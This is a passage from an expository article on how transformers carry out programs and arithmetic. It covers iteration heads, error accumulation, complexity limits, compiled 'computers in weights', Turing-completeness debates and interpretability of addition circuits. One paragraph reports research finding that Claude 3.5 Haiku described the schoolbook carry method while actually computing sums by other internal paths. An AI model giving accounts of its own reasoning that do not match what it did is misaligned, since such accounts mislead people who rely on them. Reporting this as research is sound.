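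Suppose the model has written the first two states and must now compute the third. The head in the first layer attends to the marker at the end of the input and fetches its position. The first MLP compares this with the current position to determine that the third digit comes next. The head in the second layer fetches that digit. The previous state is already in the residual stream because it is the token the model just wrote. The second MLP combines it with the digit to produce the new state. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. It serves as a program counter, which a transformer otherwise lacks.

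Interventions support this account. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers forced the two heads to attend only to these places, and fell almost to chance when they blocked either head from attending to them. A model that had learned to copy its input also reached 100 per cent accuracy on parity after they retrained only its second MLP on that task. The attention heads had learned to step through a list, and the MLP held the rule to apply at each step.

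Writing out the steps helps most when each step depends on the one before. On parity, very narrow models did better when they answered without writing out the steps, because a model can add up the 1s in any order and check whether the total is even.

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) found something similar in transformers that write out each state of a longer tracking task. MLP neurons in the late layers did much of the computation, and different sets of neurons corresponded to different states. This resembles a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. But the transformer carries the state from one step to the next through the text it writes, and the neurons compute each move afresh.

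One weakness of the Code World Model is in copying the next line of a program, a task that iteration heads perform, although nobody has shown that the model contains them. Rahmani gave it programs in which every line reshuffles the values of five variables. The model wrote out the full state after each line, but its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because it miscopied the next line and then carried out the wrong one. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still had the right values after 128 lines in 90 per cent of cases.

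### How errors accumulate

The formula for the digits of a long answer, $P=p^n$, also applies to the steps of a trace if errors are independent. At 99.9 per cent per step,

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

so 1,000 steps all succeed about 37 per cent of the time. For 100 steps the figure is 90 per cent, and for 10,000 it is 0.005 per cent. Rahmani's 90 per cent after 128 lines corresponds to about 99.92 per cent per line, which would leave a 44 per cent chance of getting through 1,000.

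Real traces follow the formula only loosely. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' model with a replaceable state predicted 96.3 per cent of single states correctly, and its CRUXEval runs took 8.3 lines on average. The formula gives 73 per cent, almost exactly the model's score. A version that worked through Python's smaller internal instructions predicted 98.8 per cent of states correctly, over an average of 38.8 instructions. The formula gives 63 per cent for this version, but it scored 73.5 per cent, perhaps because its errors were concentrated in a few difficult programs.

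Steps also differ in difficulty. Even at 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, the counter run of 14,055 steps would succeed less than once in a million attempts, so the model's accuracy on those steps must be much higher. String functions, however, become harder when chained. Rahmani selected string functions that the Code World Model got right 95.3 per cent of the time on average. At that rate, five in a row would succeed 79 per cent of the time, but the model managed 25 per cent. One transformation can leave a string that the tokenizer splits in an unusual way, which makes the next transformation harder.

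The formula assumes that any single error ruins the result. An error does not ruin it if the program never uses the affected variable again, or if the model corrects the error in time. If a model corrected half its errors in time, an accuracy of 99.9 per cent per step would be equivalent to 99.95 per cent, and a run of 1,000 steps would succeed 61 per cent of the time. If it corrected nine in ten, the run would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

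To fix a mistake, a model needs somewhere to write the correction and the information to work it out. A model that reasons in ordinary prose can go back to the program and redo a line, but a strict trace format leaves no room for corrections. If software has deleted the earlier states, the model may have to start again to recover a lost value. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad stores states but doesn't check the steps between them. A model that checks its own work may also repeat the mistake or replace a correct value with a wrong one.

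### The dispute over long puzzle solutions

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Accuracy fell to zero on the larger puzzles. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had not used up their token budget. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models have a basic limit in carrying out exact, step-by-step procedures.

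Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test partly measured how much the models could write. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. He noticed that some versions with six or more pairs have no solution, yet the researchers had counted the models as failing them. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves, the models did well.

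The objection about the river puzzle is right. The objection about length explains only some of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. At roughly ten tokens a move, 15 disks would need about 330,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed in most tests. But 10 disks would need only about 10,000. Writing a program that solves the puzzle also tests a different skill from carrying out its steps.

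Error accumulation could account for much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would solve 10 disks 36 per cent of the time and 12 disks less than 2 per cent of the time, so accuracy can fall steeply without a sudden loss of ability at a certain size. Error accumulation could also explain why supplying the algorithm helped so little, since the models may have known the method and slipped while applying it. It doesn't explain why they wrote less. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in smaller portions, and the models still struggled at around eight disks. However, they solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

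### Does the model use the steps it writes?

A model can write a correct trace before a correct answer without using the trace to get the answer. It might work out the 14 inside its layers, or recognise a familiar program, and write the steps because its training examples included them. One way to check is to change the written 7 to an 8 and let the model continue. If it answers 16, it is using the written value. If it still answers 14, it must have got the result another way.

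The evidence is mixed on whether models rely on the steps they write. When the Code World Model copies a line wrongly, its later states go wrong too, so it builds on its own text. But in Nye and colleagues' experiment with the smallest set of training programs, the scratchpad model gave the right output for 24.6 per cent of the test inputs and a fully correct trace for only 6.7 per cent. Some of the faulty traces may have contained only harmless slips, but in other cases the model probably reached its answer without relying on the steps it had written.

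## What can attention over a text compute in principle?

Nye and colleagues' models failed to learn addition without written steps, either because training missed weights that would work or because no such weights exist. Complexity theory can sometimes settle whether such weights exist. Researchers assume that the weights can be chosen freely, then work out which problems a transformer could solve as its input gets longer.

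### One forward pass

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares a single forward pass with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that turns input bits into output bits without loops. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path through it, which is how many operations must happen one after another. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT, the circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

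Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every problem a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve in one pass lies in TC0, provided that its numbers have limited precision. The number of bits can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length, so doubling the text adds only a constant number of bits. The proof replaces each part of the model with a circuit. Attention is the hardest part to replace because it adds up one value for each position, but a circuit of fixed depth can add a long list of numbers because majority gates can count. Each layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and since the number of layers is fixed, the whole model does too. With unlimited precision the proof would fail, since a single number could encode the whole text.

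TC0 includes adding and multiplying long numbers and sorting lists, so the bound gives no reason to expect models to fail at 20-digit sums. The bound rules out solving problems outside TC0 in a single pass, but it doesn't guarantee that a model can solve every problem in TC0.

Tracking five objects through repeated rearrangements is the standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC0. Running Rahmani's programs, which reshuffle the values of five variables on every line, is an instance of this problem. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing a long list of such rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class whose circuits can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If TC0's fixed-depth circuits could do it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it. Five is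 the smallest number of objects for which the problem is this hard. With four or fewer, a circuit can split the rearrangements into a few stages in which order doesn't matter and solve each stage by counting.

The bound applies to lists of unlimited length. A large enough model could compose 100 rearrangements in one pass, and the three statements of the example program pose no difficulty. But if the theorists are right, no single model with a fixed number of layers can compose lists of every length in one pass.

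### Shortcuts through long chains

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can follow a finite automaton through *n* steps with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so it doesn't need a layer for every step. It does this by combining steps before computing the state they start from.

In the example, `y = x + 4` followed by `x = y * 2` turns any starting value of `x` into

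$$x_{\text{new}}=2x+8,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=x+4$$

A model could combine these two statements without using the value of `x`, then substitute 3 to get 14 and 7. In a longer program, one round of combining would join neighbouring statements into pairs, the next would join the pairs into groups of four, and ten rounds would cover 1,024 statements.

The method suits simple state tracking better than arbitrary programs because it depends on the combined steps staying simple. For an automaton, a combined step is a table that gives the final state for every possible starting state. Tracking the arrangement of five objects takes a table with 120 rows. A program with only two 8-bit variables has 65,536 joint states, and each further 8-bit variable multiplies that number by 256. A formula such as 2*x* + 8 is much shorter than a table, but if-statements and products of variables can make formulas grow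 quickly.

For some automata, Liu and colleagues found shortcuts that need no additional layers as the input grows. Parity is an example, because the order of the 1s doesn't matter. Barrington's result makes it likely that tracking the order of five objects as they are rearranged takes at least slightly more layers as the input grows.

### How written steps raise the limit

Writing the steps out lets a model reuse its layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) works out how much this helps for different numbers of steps. As before, the results apply to models whose precision can grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and some require small changes to how the model normalises its vectors.

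| Written steps for an input of length *n* | Rough number for *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | 10 | Little more, and nothing that needs more than a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Proportional to *n* | 1,000 | Everything that a finite automaton can decide, including the five-object problem |
| Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

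The five objects illustrate the third row. The model writes down the new arrangement after each instruction, so it needs one small step per instruction. Filler tokens, by contrast, make the equivalent circuit wider but not deeper, so a model with polynomially many of them stays within TC0.

The last row combines two arguments. An ordinary computer can run the transformer itself in polynomial time, so written steps can't take the model beyond that class. Conversely, the model can imitate a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, by writing a token for each of its moves. A Turing machine's head moves along a tape one cell at a time, so to fetch a distant value it has to pass over every cell in between.

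A Turing machine is a poor guide to how efficiently a transformer could run a real program, because it moves through its memory one cell at a time. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, give sorting as an example. A computer that can go straight to any memory cell sorts *n* items in about *n* log *n* steps, but a Turing machine imitating those steps can take about *n*² log *n*. They asked whether a transformer could run the faster version directly.

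### Random-access memory from a text that only grows

One construction treats the text as a log. Whenever the program changes a value in memory, the model appends a record with the cell's address and new value. To read a cell, the model attends to the latest record with that address. The program can therefore update its memory even though existing records never change.

The log also stores the program counter at address 0. Suppose `x` has address 1, `y` has address 2, and the lines of the example are numbered from 0. Every cell starts at 0, so a read that finds no record returns 0.

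| Line | What attention reads | Records that the model appends |
|---|---|---|
| 0: `x = 3` | Counter: no record, so 0 | `x` is 3; counter is 1 |
| 1: `y = x + 4` | Counter: 1; `x`: 3 | `y` is 7; counter is 2 |
| 2: `x = y * 2` | Counter: 2; `y`: 7 | `x` is 14; counter is 3 |
| 3: `print(x)` | Counter: 3; `x`: 14 | Output is 14; stop |

On the last line, two records match the address of `x`. The 3 is still in the text, but attention selects the later record and returns 14. A loop would use the same mechanism, with the model appending a record that sets the counter back to an earlier line.

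Attention can match an address by taking the dot product of a query and a key. If addresses have four bits and the model represents each bit as −1 or +1, the address of `x` is (−1, −1, −1, +1). Its dot product is 4 with itself, 2 with the counter's address and 0 with the address of `y`. Only an exact match scores 4. If several records have that address, a rule that ties go to the rightmost position selects the latest one.

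Li and colleagues' construction needs two attention steps for each read. The first finds the latest record with the right address, and the second fetches the value, which is at a known distance from that record. At each token, the model reads the counter, uses an MLP to identify the current line, and fetches the values that the line uses. If an address is stored in a variable, as when a program reads item *i* of a list, the model needs a second round of reads. Another MLP carries out the operation, and the model writes the result into the text one bit at a time.

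The trace's length depends on the word size *w*, the number of bits in a value or an address. For a program that takes *t* steps, the length is proportional to *tw*, or *tw*² if the program multiplies or divides arbitrary numbers. (The doubling in the example doesn't require the longer trace, because a processor can double a number by shifting its bits.) A run of a million steps needs words of about 20 bits, so the trace takes 20 million tokens, or 400 million with multiplication, leaving out constant factors. Imitating a Turing machine could take a trillion. Li and colleagues also show that no trace that spells out every word in a fixed alphabet can be shorter than about *tw*.

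Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, turns this lookup into a type of attention. Queries and keys consist only of −1s and +1s, and the output at position *i* is

$$o_i=\begin{cases}v_\ell, & \text{where }\ell\text{ is the latest }j<i\text{ with }k_j=q_i\\[2pt]0, & \text{if there is no such }j\end{cases}$$

An ordinary attention head blends values, but this one returns a single value or nothing. Software can therefore store each head's keys and values in a dictionary, a structure that finds an entry by its key without scanning the others. When a key comes up again, the new value replaces the old one, which no later query could have retrieved anyway. In the example, the dictionary would drop the 3 as soon as the model had written the record for 14. The text still only grows, but the software can now overwrite entries in the stored state.

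Brösamle proves that such transformers can simulate a computer with random-access memory by writing out steps, and that such a computer can simulate them efficiently. The work for each token doesn't depend on the text's length, and the memory grows only with the number of different keys. He knows of no other form of attention with such a two-way correspondence.

In both constructions, the model writes out its steps, so the records it looks up are text it generated. Attention could use the same kind of lookup on results that exist only in cached vectors, as the hypothesis of improvised working memory proposes. But within a single pass, the limit on depth would apply again.

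### Percepta's computer made of weights

In March 2026 the AI company Percepta announced a working machine of this kind, which its *Field Notes* (2026) describe as a computer inside a transformer that executes C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains the design. A C program is first compiled to WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set. The instructions enter the text as tokens, and the transformer writes a trace of running them, using at most five tokens per instruction.

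When a program adds 3 and 5, its trace records that 3 goes onto a stack, then 5, and then that an addition leaves 8 and shortens the stack by one. The model can calculate the height of the stack by adding up these changes (+1, +1 and −1 make 1), so it doesn't have to store the height. An attention head gives every position the same weight, which yields the average change, and multiplying that by the number of positions gives the sum. The model finds its place in the program the same way, by summing the jumps and single steps so far.

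Reading a stored value takes a lookup by index, and Percepta restricts each head to keys with only two numbers. A key of the form (2*j*, −*j*²) is enough to find index *i* with the query (*i*, 1), because the score is

$$2ij-j^2=i^2-(i-j)^2$$

which is highest when *j* equals *i*. For index 3, the keys for 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. Two records for the same index would tie, and the average of an old 3 and a new 14 would be useless, so later records also need a slightly higher score.

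The system is fast because its two-number keys can be treated as points on a plane. The point with the highest score always lies on the outer boundary of the set, so software can search only the boundary. The search time grows with the logarithm of the trace's length, so a trace of a million tokens takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million. Citing the company's own figures, Tzamos claims that the system generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. At that speed, it could generate about 5.4 million tokens in three minutes.

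Percepta built this model rather than finding it inside a trained language model. Tzamos writes that the model "learns" an interpreter, but he also mentions "compilation machinery" that the company built to generate the weights. The published design has seven layers and vectors of 36 numbers, which works out to about 64,000 weights besides the vocabulary tables. That is far too small for a language model in the usual sense, but it shows that a fairly standard transformer can run long programs exactly if someone sets the weights for that purpose.

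Other designs do not use append-only text. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues programmed a transformer by choosing its weights and ran it in a loop over an input that held both instructions and memory. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) runs compiled C programs similarly. Its eight layers fetch an instruction, read its operands, calculate, write the result to the right column of the input and update the program counter, so one forward pass executes one instruction. The last layer also corrects values that have drifted slightly, returning them to exactly −1 or +1. Because every column can read from every other and the loop can change all of them, Loom has the overwritable memory that a language model lacks. This memory has a fixed size, with room for 928 instructions in the default version.

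Engineers have also added constructed processors to trained language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two projects that compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B and one that compiles a parallel processor into the smaller Qwen3.5-2B. A correct result from such a model would come from the added processor, so it would not be evidence of how Qwen calculates by itself.

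### Can one fixed model run every program?

A system is Turing-complete, or universal, if it can compute anything that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. Two papers from 2024 claim in different ways that language models are Turing-complete.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini tested an existing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used a system that repeatedly reads the first few symbols in a queue, adds one or two to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first. They showed that 2,027 such rules are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, and wrote a prompt with which Gemini applied every rule correctly. Because the model receives only a few symbols from the queue at each step, these results show that it can run the system for any number of steps, as long as it always gives the same output for the same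 input.

The result doesn't show that Gemini can run programs reliably when it reads them in the usual way. A lookup table with 2,027 rows could do the same job. Software outside the model holds the queue, which provides the unlimited memory.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues, in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt acts as the program, so the weights stay the same for every task. They constructed this transformer for the proof, so the result does not directly show what trained models can do.

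In *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) object that many such proofs don't describe a model that anyone could deploy. A real model can read only a fixed maximum length of text at once, called its context window, and its numbers have a fixed precision. Most of the proofs, including that of Qiu and colleagues, let the context window, the precision or both grow with the length of the text. Cui and colleagues argue that these proofs describe a family of transformers, with a larger one for each longer input, and don't show that any single transformer is universal.

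Li and colleagues also have a version of the log for models whose vectors stay the same size. It represents each address by four numbers, which requires high numerical precision. An exact match scores 1, but comparing addresses 999 and 1,000 gives a score only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1. Common 32-bit arithmetic would round that score to 1 and confuse the two cells. Giving each bit of the address its own entry avoids this problem, but then the vectors have to grow.

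When a text no longer fits in the context window, software has to select the model's next input. Cui and colleagues show that this selection determines how powerful the whole system is, even if the model stays the same.

| How the software handles the text | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| It replaces older text with a summary of limited length | At most what a finite automaton can |
| It shows the start of a queue, deletes the first token and appends one | What a computer can with memory proportional to the input |
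| It does the same but may append two tokens | Everything that is computable |
| It lets the model read and write an external memory | Everything that is computable |

With summaries, everything the system remembers has to fit into the window. A window of fixed size can hold only a finite number of texts, so the system can be in only a finite number of states. It can't check a sum of two binary numbers of arbitrary length, because it would need to remember all the digits of the first while reading the second. The queue in the second row never gets longer than the input, since each step removes as many tokens as it adds. If a step can add two new tokens, the queue and therefore the memory can grow.

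Strictly, a laptop isn't universal either, because its memory is finite. People call it universal because they can attach more storage without changing the processor. This comparison supports Cui and colleagues, since more storage helps a language model only if something brings the right part of it into the window. Their result about summaries matters less for programs that fit comfortably into the window, as most of the programs tested so far do.

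Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, find a difficulty with ordinary attention even when precision is unlimited. The softmax function gives every position some weight, and in a fixed model the scores can't exceed a certain size. As the text grows, the weight on any one position therefore shrinks. Suppose that the right record has a scaled score 10 higher than every other. It gets about 96 per cent of the weight among 1,000 other records but only 18 per cent among 100,000. Qiao and colleagues prove that for a model with *L* layers and a text of length *n*, changing one earlier token moves the final vector by at most a constant times

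$$\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

On a long enough text, changing a single digit hardly affects the model's output, even when it changes the correct answer. A fixed transformer therefore can't compute functions that are this sensitive to single digits at every length while keeping a fixed margin between the right token and the next best. The write-log avoids this problem under the assumption that attention ignores everything except the best match. Qiao and colleagues show that an agent, in which transformers work in a loop with tools and a separate memory, can be Turing-complete again.

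### From possible weights to trained weights

All the positive results so far show that suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps on examples, so it may never find those weights. *ALTA* presents a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights, which helps to distinguish failures of training from limits of the architecture. If compiled weights solve a task at which trained models of the same design fail, the architecture can't be the reason for the failure.

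Transformers do learn some shortcuts in training. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on a range of automata and got almost perfect scores on inputs like those in training, but accuracy dropped when they changed the kind of input. So a model can learn a method that works on typical sequences without learning the automaton's rule, and researchers have to experiment on trained models to find out how they track state.

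Parity shows why a solution that exists may be hard to learn. Flipping any one digit changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that transformers which compute such functions on long inputs sit at isolated points in the space of possible weights. A small change to the weights spoils the solution, so training gets little signal from nearby weights and tends towards functions that depend less on single digits.

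Exact lookup raises a related problem at the start of training. Brösamle used 64-bit keys, and two random keys of that length match with a probability of about 1 in 18 billion billion. Almost no query finds a match at first, so the heads return zeros and there is hardly anything to improve. He therefore began with soft attention, which accepts partial matches, and gradually made it stricter until it was almost exact. Small models trained this way learned to store and recall many pairs of tokens. His largest language model, with 834 million parameters, predicted text about as well as an ordinary transformer with slightly more than half as many parameters, and he calls the method a first attempt.

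## How does a model do a sum inside a single forward pass?

Researchers can learn which method a network acquired in training by examining its internal computations. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this for a single-layer transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. The limit was 113, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023).

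Such a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets unseen sums right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the jump is less sudden than it looks, because a general method gradually strengthens in the weights and the network later removes what it memorised.

### Addition as rotation

The method places each number on a circle and adds by turning. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 at 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

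$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

$$\sin\omega(a+b)=\sin\omega a\,\cos\omega b+\cos\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

Here ω is the angle per unit, 30 degrees on the clock. For 8 and 6, the cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and the sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* a score of cos ω(*a* + *b* − *c*), as *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes. On the clock, the right answer, 2 o'clock, scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, so a little noise could put one of them ahead. A second circle that turns 150 degrees per unit gives those neighbours −0.87. With both scores added, 2 o'clock gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular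 Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to eight of these circles, or frequencies, and that other training settings can produce a different method for the same task.

Modular multiplication keeps only the remainder after dividing the product by a fixed number. The network's method for this looked much messier than its method for addition until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed it in terms of exponents. The network turns multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. When dividing by 7, for example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3⁴ leaves a remainder of 4. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1, as does 2 × 4.

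### Two paths to 95

These small networks were trained on only one kind of sum, whereas language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how one language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs, made of 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret. They then mapped which features activated which others on this prompt.

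Researchers found that a model adding 36 and 59 used two parallel paths. On one, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate features for a sum near 92. On the other, features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activate features for a sum that ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. This method needs no carry, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five identifies the right one.

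The features for 6 and 9 work like one entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses them in text that contains no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

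When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But when the researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while a separate process shaped the circuits that add. The explanation also came after the answer, so unlike a trace written in advance, it couldn't have helped the model reach 95.

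It is unclear how many of Haiku's sums follow these paths. The map describes the substitute model, which reproduces Haiku imperfectly, although experiments on Haiku itself supported the main links. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose successful cases to present.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the rotation method in three language models. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 and Pythia-6.9B 77.2. They propose that the vector for a number *a* is approximately

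$$h_a= C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The brackets hold nine numbers, and the matrix *C* converts them into the model's much longer vector. The first of the nine grows steadily with *a*, while each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle. A line and one circle together form a helix, like a spiral staircase on which every tenth step lies directly above the one ten steps earlier.

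The circles divide the work of adding 36 and 59 as follows.

| Period | 36 on this circle | 59 on this circle | Sum on this circle | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | About 95 |

The short periods matter because neighbouring numbers lie so close together on the circle with period 100 that slight noise could turn 95 into 94.

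Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix formula by activation patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with one the formula produced for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector, so the formula recovered about 86 per cent of the effect. A general statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised the score by 6.13. On some other tasks, the summary did better than the formula. For multiplying by 1.5, for instance, the formula recovered only 66 per cent of the effect, which suggests that the vectors contain something else that matters for that task.

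In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. When the researchers held all but about 1 per cent of the neurons at their average values, the model still solved 80 per cent of the sums. When they also replaced the input to that 1 per cent with values from a helix formula, about three quarters of the performance remained.

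Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices using the cosine identity, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. They also found weaker evidence for a helix of the sum in Llama than in the other two models.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models have no general algorithm for arithmetic. They studied all four basic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. By patching one component at a time, they found a set of MLPs and a few attention heads in Llama 3 8B that preserved 96 per cent of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

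Nikankin and colleagues then selected about 200 neurons per layer for each operation, roughly 1.5 per cent, from the MLPs in the upper half of the model. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For 226 − 68, one active neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a certain remainder. Each makes 158 slightly more likely without singling it out, and together they can give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and their software matched 91 per cent of the selected neurons to at least one heuristic.

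To test the account, they switched off all neurons of one heuristic type and measured accuracy on the sums to which that heuristic applies. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent. Other heuristics still supported the right answer, which would explain why accuracy didn't fall further. They also selected neurons for each sum, using only the heuristics that should apply to it. Switching off 25 of these neurons per layer in Pythia brought accuracy close to zero, far lower than switching off randomly chosen heuristic neurons did. The same happened at every stage of training they examined, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

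On average, Llama's heuristic neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support on the sums it got wrong than on those it got right. Either some neurons failed to activate when they should have, or they supported the right answer too weakly. A shortage of heuristics wasn't the cause, because more heuristic neurons applied, on average, to the sums Llama got wrong.

### One mechanism at two levels

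The two accounts differ on how general the method is. A rotation works for any pair of numbers in its range, while a collection of memorised patterns may not cover every pair. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models represent numbers partly by periodic features, but consider this only one part of a more complex mechanism.

Some of the disagreement comes from describing the model at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would see it as part of the circle with period 10. Haiku's two paths fit either description. The neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is harder to fit into the helix, because on a circle with period 100 it should also respond to results between 250 and 280.

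Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the two accounts at the level of single neurons. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. These fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent. Most of the new errors in the second case were in sums of two large numbers, perhaps because the selection had missed some neurons with long periods.

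Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, the model gave more probability to numbers near the right answer that had the wrong parity. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical essay, describes such a circuit as several parallel computations that are ambiguous alone but together determine the answer. This description also fits the bag of heuristics, except that the heuristics are now organised by period.

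Llama uses the same neurons to work out which month comes six months after August. It treats August as 8, computes 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle of 12 and could rotate around that instead. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. Patching from the month question into a sum usually produced 14, or sometimes 114. Llama often answers wrongly when asked for the month twenty months after October. In 63 per cent of patching tests on such wrong answers, it had computed the correct sum (here 30) but converted it to the wrong month.

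These results also narrow down the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The identities require multiplication, and each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the vector. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one number from each reading, but on plain sums both readings in every neuron responded to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and caution that others may work differently.

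The mechanism doesn't seem to depend much on how the sum is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models, and found a core set of heuristic neurons shared by all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit and not from separate circuits. But these neurons are in the upper half of the model, where the answer is already forming, so the copied activity may have carried the right answer with it. The original error could still occur in the lower layers, where the model processes the question.

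### Carries in long sums

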